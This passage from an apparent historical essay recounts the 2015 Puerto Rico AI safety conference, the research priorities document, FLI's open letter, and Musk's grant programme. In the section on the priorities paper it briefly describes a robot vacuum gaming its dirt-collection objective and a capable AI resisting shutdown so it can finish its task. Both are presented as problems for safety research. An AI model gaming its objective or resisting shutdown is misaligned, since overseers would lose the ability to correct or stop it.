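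Saturday and Sunday also had long breaks, with four hours between the morning and afternoon sessions. After lunch, guests had two and a quarter hours for what the programme called "free play/breakout sessions on the beach", followed by coffee and 15 minutes for the groups to report back. With so little time for reports, the main purpose of the breakout sessions was probably to let people who had never met get to know one another. Tegmark half-jokingly suggests that "the sunshine and the wine" may have contributed to the consensus.

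The organisers have not explained the order of the sessions, apart from the request to hold some questions until Sunday afternoon, but it looks well suited to a nervous audience. The economics session came first, and guests could take part in it without believing in superintelligence. The most controversial subject came after they had spent a day and a half together, and a banquet by the beach followed it. The last session covered cars, weapons and liability, so guests did not leave straight after an argument about the end of humanity.

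There may be simpler explanations, such as the speakers' travel plans or a wish to move from the near future to the distant one, although the law session breaks that pattern. Russell also spoke about the long-term future on the first morning, so the organisers did not hide the subject until Sunday.

People from the risk organisations also made up a smaller share of the speakers than of the audience. Of the 29 named speakers and panellists, only Bostrom, Tallinn and Yudkowsky were among the 18 guests from those organisations, unless one also counts Mallah, an FLI volunteer. All three appeared in the same session. The programme listed Bostrom as "Oxford", Tallinn as "Skype founder" and Mallah as "Cambridge Semantics". Yudkowsky was the only person it listed under an organisation devoted to AI risk.

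## Preparing the research agenda, the open letter and the grant money

Before the guests arrived at the Puerto Rico conference, FLI had already drafted a list of research topics, and Elon Musk had privately offered millions of dollars for work on them. The guests discussed and improved the list, and nearly all of them signed a short letter supporting it.

### Drafting the list

During 2014 the organisers collected ideas for AI safety research from around the world and asked for comments as the list grew. Tegmark says that Stuart Russell and a group of young volunteers, especially Daniel Dewey, János Kramár and Richard Mallah, helped condense it into a document for discussion at the conference.

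The published version divides the credit a little differently. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a version of an article from the winter 2015 issue of *AI Magazine*, acknowledges "major input" from Kramár and Mallah to the first draft. The two FLI volunteers may therefore have done a good deal of the early work, but they are not listed as authors. The Future of Humanity Institute entry for a "technical agenda author" probably refers to Dewey, the only one of the three authors who worked there.

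The acknowledgements also list 18 people who gave feedback. Six of them sat on the scientific organising committee, and only one, Luke Muehlhauser, came from MIRI, FHI or CSER. At least two, Eric Horvitz and the MIT computer scientist Leslie Pack Kaelbling, do not appear in the conference photograph, so FLI probably sought comments outside the meeting as well.

According to Tegmark, participants' comments improved and completed an existing draft of the document. His account is more exact than some announcements, which made the document sound like the conference's own work. CSER (2015) wrote on 15 January that the conference had "resulted in" the paper, and Conn called it the meeting's "key product". Without the earlier draft, it is hard to tell how much the guests changed, but they and the authors had little time, because FLI released the letter, with the document attached, six days after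 the meeting ended.

MIRI's researchers also wrote a series of overview papers for the conference on their technical agenda. These are probably the six MIRI technical reports dated 2014 that the published priorities paper cites, on problems such as how an AI system could learn human values. MIRI was therefore much more prominent in the research agenda than on the conference programme.

Tegmark and Russell used a similar method ten years later. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes how an eight-member planning committee that included both men sent a draft list of AI safety research priorities to everyone attending a conference in Singapore, then revised it over several rounds. The conference had more than 100 participants, including government representatives.

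### What the document proposed

The short-term part covers economics, law and ethics, and computer science. Economists could forecast which jobs machines would take over first and study policies to limit the harm. Lawyers and ethicists could work on liability for self-driving cars, or on whether anyone could define autonomous weapons precisely enough to ban them.

The computer science topics fall under four headings. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties. Validity means making sure that a system with those properties does not also behave in unwanted ways. Security is protection against deliberate manipulation, and control is people's ability to intervene once the system is running.

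Russell and colleagues illustrate validity with a robot vacuum cleaner whose designer has told it to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its dirt container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. A proof about such a robot has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The proof can be correct and the robot still useless, because ψ counts dirt collected when the owner wanted a clean floor. The robot may also misbehave if φ is false in the real world. Further proofs cannot show that ψ was the right requirement, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

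The long-term part concerns systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues argued that few researchers would confidently call the chance of such systems negligible, though they did not argue that the systems were close. They used Tegmark's comparison with home insurance to justify a modest investment. They also recalled that physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

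This part uses the same four headings. Under "control", Russell and colleagues discuss the worry, which Tallinn also described, that a very capable system would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then no longer finish its task. Researchers call a system without this tendency corrigible. Russell and colleagues suggested looking for utility functions, the numerical scores by which a system ranks outcomes, that would give it no reason to resist shutdown.

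The paper leaves the most controversial subject, the intelligence explosion, until the end. It introduces the idea by quoting the AAAI panel of 2008–2009, including the panel's scepticism, and Stanford's *One Hundred Year Study*. A sceptical reader would therefore have seen that established AI researchers had already judged the idea worth studying. GiveWell quoted the same passage from FLI's document in August 2015, so the passage predates the magazine version.

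### The open letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), has the same title as the attached document and shares most of the wording of that document's introduction. The signatories recommended more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They mentioned the end of disease and poverty as a conceivable benefit. They did not mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control, and Tegmark notes that the most alarmist word in the letter was "pitfalls". The attached document covered the harder topics as examples of worthwhile research, so people could sign the letter without giving an opinion on any of them.

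Two years after the Puerto Rico conference, participants at FLI's Asilomar conference endorsed a set of principles that included planning for "catastrophic or existential risks". Tegmark writes that there was no way a similar list could have been adopted in Puerto Rico.

The organisers passed the letter around at the conference, and almost everyone signed. FLI released it on 11 January. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced it that day, and Musk tweeted a link. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories that day, including Stephen Hawking, Peter Norvig and Horvitz. None of these three is in the conference photograph. FLI must have collected some signatures elsewhere, so the figure does not show how many guests signed.

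The public could then add their names. FLI's page gives the total number of signatures as more than 8,000 in its text and 11,251 in its header, presumably from different dates. Volunteers in Boston and India checked the names in shifts and removed prank entries such as "HAL 9000" and "Skynet".

Yann LeCun signed the open letter, as did Oren Etzioni, a critic of fears about AI, although neither appears to have gone to Puerto Rico. The letter therefore reached beyond the people FLI had selected for the meeting, but signing it did not mean that somebody feared superintelligence. Richard Sutton, who had criticised the premise of much safety research in his talk, is not on FLI's list of prominent signatories, though that list is only a selection.

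Tegmark claims that the letter made it harder to dismiss people concerned about AI safety as ignorant, since leading AI researchers now agreed with them. Those researchers agreed that safety research was worthwhile, which was a real change in what the field would endorse publicly, but they had not agreed about how dangerous AI was.

GiveWell's staff were unsure what the signatories had meant, but thought the letter gave some reason for concern either way. If the signatories supported research on losing control of advanced AI, their opinion deserved weight. If they had signed without thinking about it, then people well placed to examine the danger might be failing to do so. The second half of this argument is weak, because a researcher could have considered the danger, judged it remote and signed to support research on the other topics.

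### Musk's offer and his objection

On 2 August 2014 Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and described AI as "potentially more dangerous than nukes", which brought him to FLI's attention. Tegmark got in touch, and they spoke by phone a few weeks later. Musk agreed to join FLI's scientific advisory board and attend the conference. He also said he might fund a research programme on AI safety, which FLI would announce in Puerto Rico.

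They first met in October, in a small room at MIT, just after the talk in which Musk compared AI to a demon. They continued planning there, but Musk had still not committed to paying.

On 27 December, less than a week before the guests were due, Tegmark spoke to Musk by phone. "I don't think this is gonna work," Musk told him. Musk worried that a safety research programme might create a false sense of security, and that reckless researchers would press ahead while only pretending to care about safety. Andrew Ng had almost the opposite objection, that talk of risk could slow the field down.

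Tegmark replied by describing the benefits of making the subject mainstream and getting more AI researchers to work on it. The call then dropped. Musk emailed afterward to say that the documents looked fine and that he was happy to give $5 million over three years, adding, "Maybe we should make it $10M?"

Tegmark's reply, as he reports it, did not really answer the objection. Musk worried that developers would use the programme as cover, and a larger, more respectable field would give them better cover. A stronger answer would have been that developers were already going ahead with almost no safety research to point to, so refusing to fund any would not have held them back, while some of the research might prove useful.

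The objection applies to companies as well as grants. Musk later helped launch OpenAI, a nonprofit company that Tegmark lists among the signs of growing work on AI safety. But a company that sets out to build beneficial AI also adds to the number of people building powerful AI, and its good intentions may reassure outsiders more than they should.

At the conference, Musk met Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark in their hotel room and approved the detailed plans for the grants. The next day they filmed an interview with him about why he wanted to support the work. FLI planned to announce the donation at 7 p.m. on Sunday 4 January, at the end of the session on the intelligence explosion.

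Fifteen minutes before the organisers were due to leave for that session, Musk's assistant called to say that Musk might not be able to make the announcement. SpaceX was two days from a rocket launch and hoped to land the first stage on a ship at sea, which nobody had done before. Its staff did not want other news about Musk to distract from the launch. Anthony Aguirre pointed out that the AI researchers did not want publicity either. They agreed that Musk would announce a donation without naming the sum, and that Tegmark would use the Chatham House Rule to keep the donation quiet for nine days if the rocket reached the space station, or longer if it exploded.

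Tegmark and Musk arrived at the session a few minutes late. At the end, Tegmark asked the panellists to stay in their seats without telling them why, then handed the microphone to Musk, who promised a large amount of money for AI safety research. The audience applauded loudly, and everyone went out to the bar and the banquet.

Conn's review of 2015 implies that Musk announced $10 million at the conference. Tegmark's account is more likely to be right, because he was moderating the session and gives a specific reason for withholding the figure. The conference programme, which the Future of Life Institute published later, does not mention a donation.

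The sum became public on 15 January, when Musk tweeted a link to FLI's announcement. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reproduced the announcement the same day. In it, Musk said he agreed with leading AI researchers that AI safety was important, and added, "I'm today committing $10M". The press coverage was what the organisers had feared. The Christian Science Monitor's headline was *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015).

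### Awarding the grants

FLI opened applications a week later. It could move that quickly because Tegmark and Aguirre had spent years running similar competitions in physics. The call for proposals, which GiveWell summarised, repeated the priorities document's definitions of verification, validity, security and control almost word for word. FLI was now using the document, which had begun as something for guests to discuss, to tell applicants what it would fund.

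About 300 teams applied for a total of roughly $100 million. Tegmark writes that government agencies had until then given such work essentially no support, so the response showed that many researchers would work on these topics if they had funding. It does not show how many had become worried about AI, because the topics were broad and some applicants may have been describing work they already wanted to do.

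A panel of AI professors and other researchers chose 37 teams, which FLI announced on 1 July. Sources differ on how much money was awarded. Conn and Fortune (2015) report $7 million for this first round. The figure in the title of FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* probably covers the whole programme, including both Musk's $10 million and a contribution from Open Philanthropy. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* describes the entire $10 million as funding for the 37 projects, with another $1.5 million for a research centre. One $136,000 project studied how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control", a question the priorities document had raised.

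The organisations that had been warning about AI did well. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), FHI and CSER were to share a grant of £1 million, evidently the $1.5 million for the centre. MIRI received $300,000 directly and a part in some joint projects. If the centre's money came out of the first $7 million, these organisations received about a quarter of it, a large share for three small institutes, although they employed many of the few people with experience of the subject.

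### What the conference caused

Participants praised the conference. Bart Selman emailed Tegmark that he had "honestly never seen a better organized or more exciting" scientific meeting. In MIRI's 2015 account, Nate Soares, who had expected objections but found agreement, called the conference the turning point and predicted that some people would see it as the birthplace of AI alignment as a field.

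Both men had reasons to give generous accounts. Selman had helped organise the scientific programme. Soares was writing for MIRI's donors just before a fundraiser, and the grants that followed the conference were worth about a quarter of MIRI's 2014 revenue. His surprise could still have been sincere, and Tegmark also reports unusual agreement. GiveWell's staff were closer to outsiders, although Open Philanthropy, which helped pay for the grants, was then a GiveWell project. They wrote only that mainstream computer scientists had given the risks limited attention before the letter came out.

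Musk discussed funding the programme by phone in the late summer of 2014 and offered the money on 27 December, before the researchers had met. This also weakens the claim in FLI's July announcement, which Soares largely repeated, that seeing "widespread agreement" among AI researchers had moved him to fund it. Their agreement may have strengthened his resolve, since he could still have changed his mind, but it cannot explain the offer, which is better explained by Bostrom's book and Tegmark's persistence.

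Other changes were under way. Soares listed the first workshop on safety and ethics at AAAI's annual conference among the developments that followed Puerto Rico. It took place later in January 2015 and included papers by Soares and Tegmark, so AAAI must have arranged it before the Puerto Rico conference. Horvitz had already launched the Stanford study. Selman told the Puerto Rico conference that faster progress in AI was changing researchers' minds, and *Superintelligence* and the publicity of 2014 had made the subject familiar to people who had never heard of FLI. Soares gave some credit to much earlier discussions at summits and on blogs, in which MIRI had played a large part.

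The conference's own contribution is clearest in the letter and the grants. It gave prominent AI researchers a chance to endorse safety research together rather than alone. FLI could then publish their names four days before it announced the grant money, so researchers who heard about the grants already knew that respected colleagues considered the work worthwhile. Conn also credits the meeting and the letter with inspiring a group of economists and business leaders to publish their own letter on AI's effects on the economy.

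Tegmark counted scores of technical publications and dozens of workshops on AI safety over the next two years, many of them supported by FLI. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, as AI systems improved and more people read Bostrom. Musk might also have found another way to spend $10 million on AI safety. Without the conference, he would have had no ready-made list of projects backed by so many AI researchers, and the money might have gone mainly to the few organisations already working on the problem.
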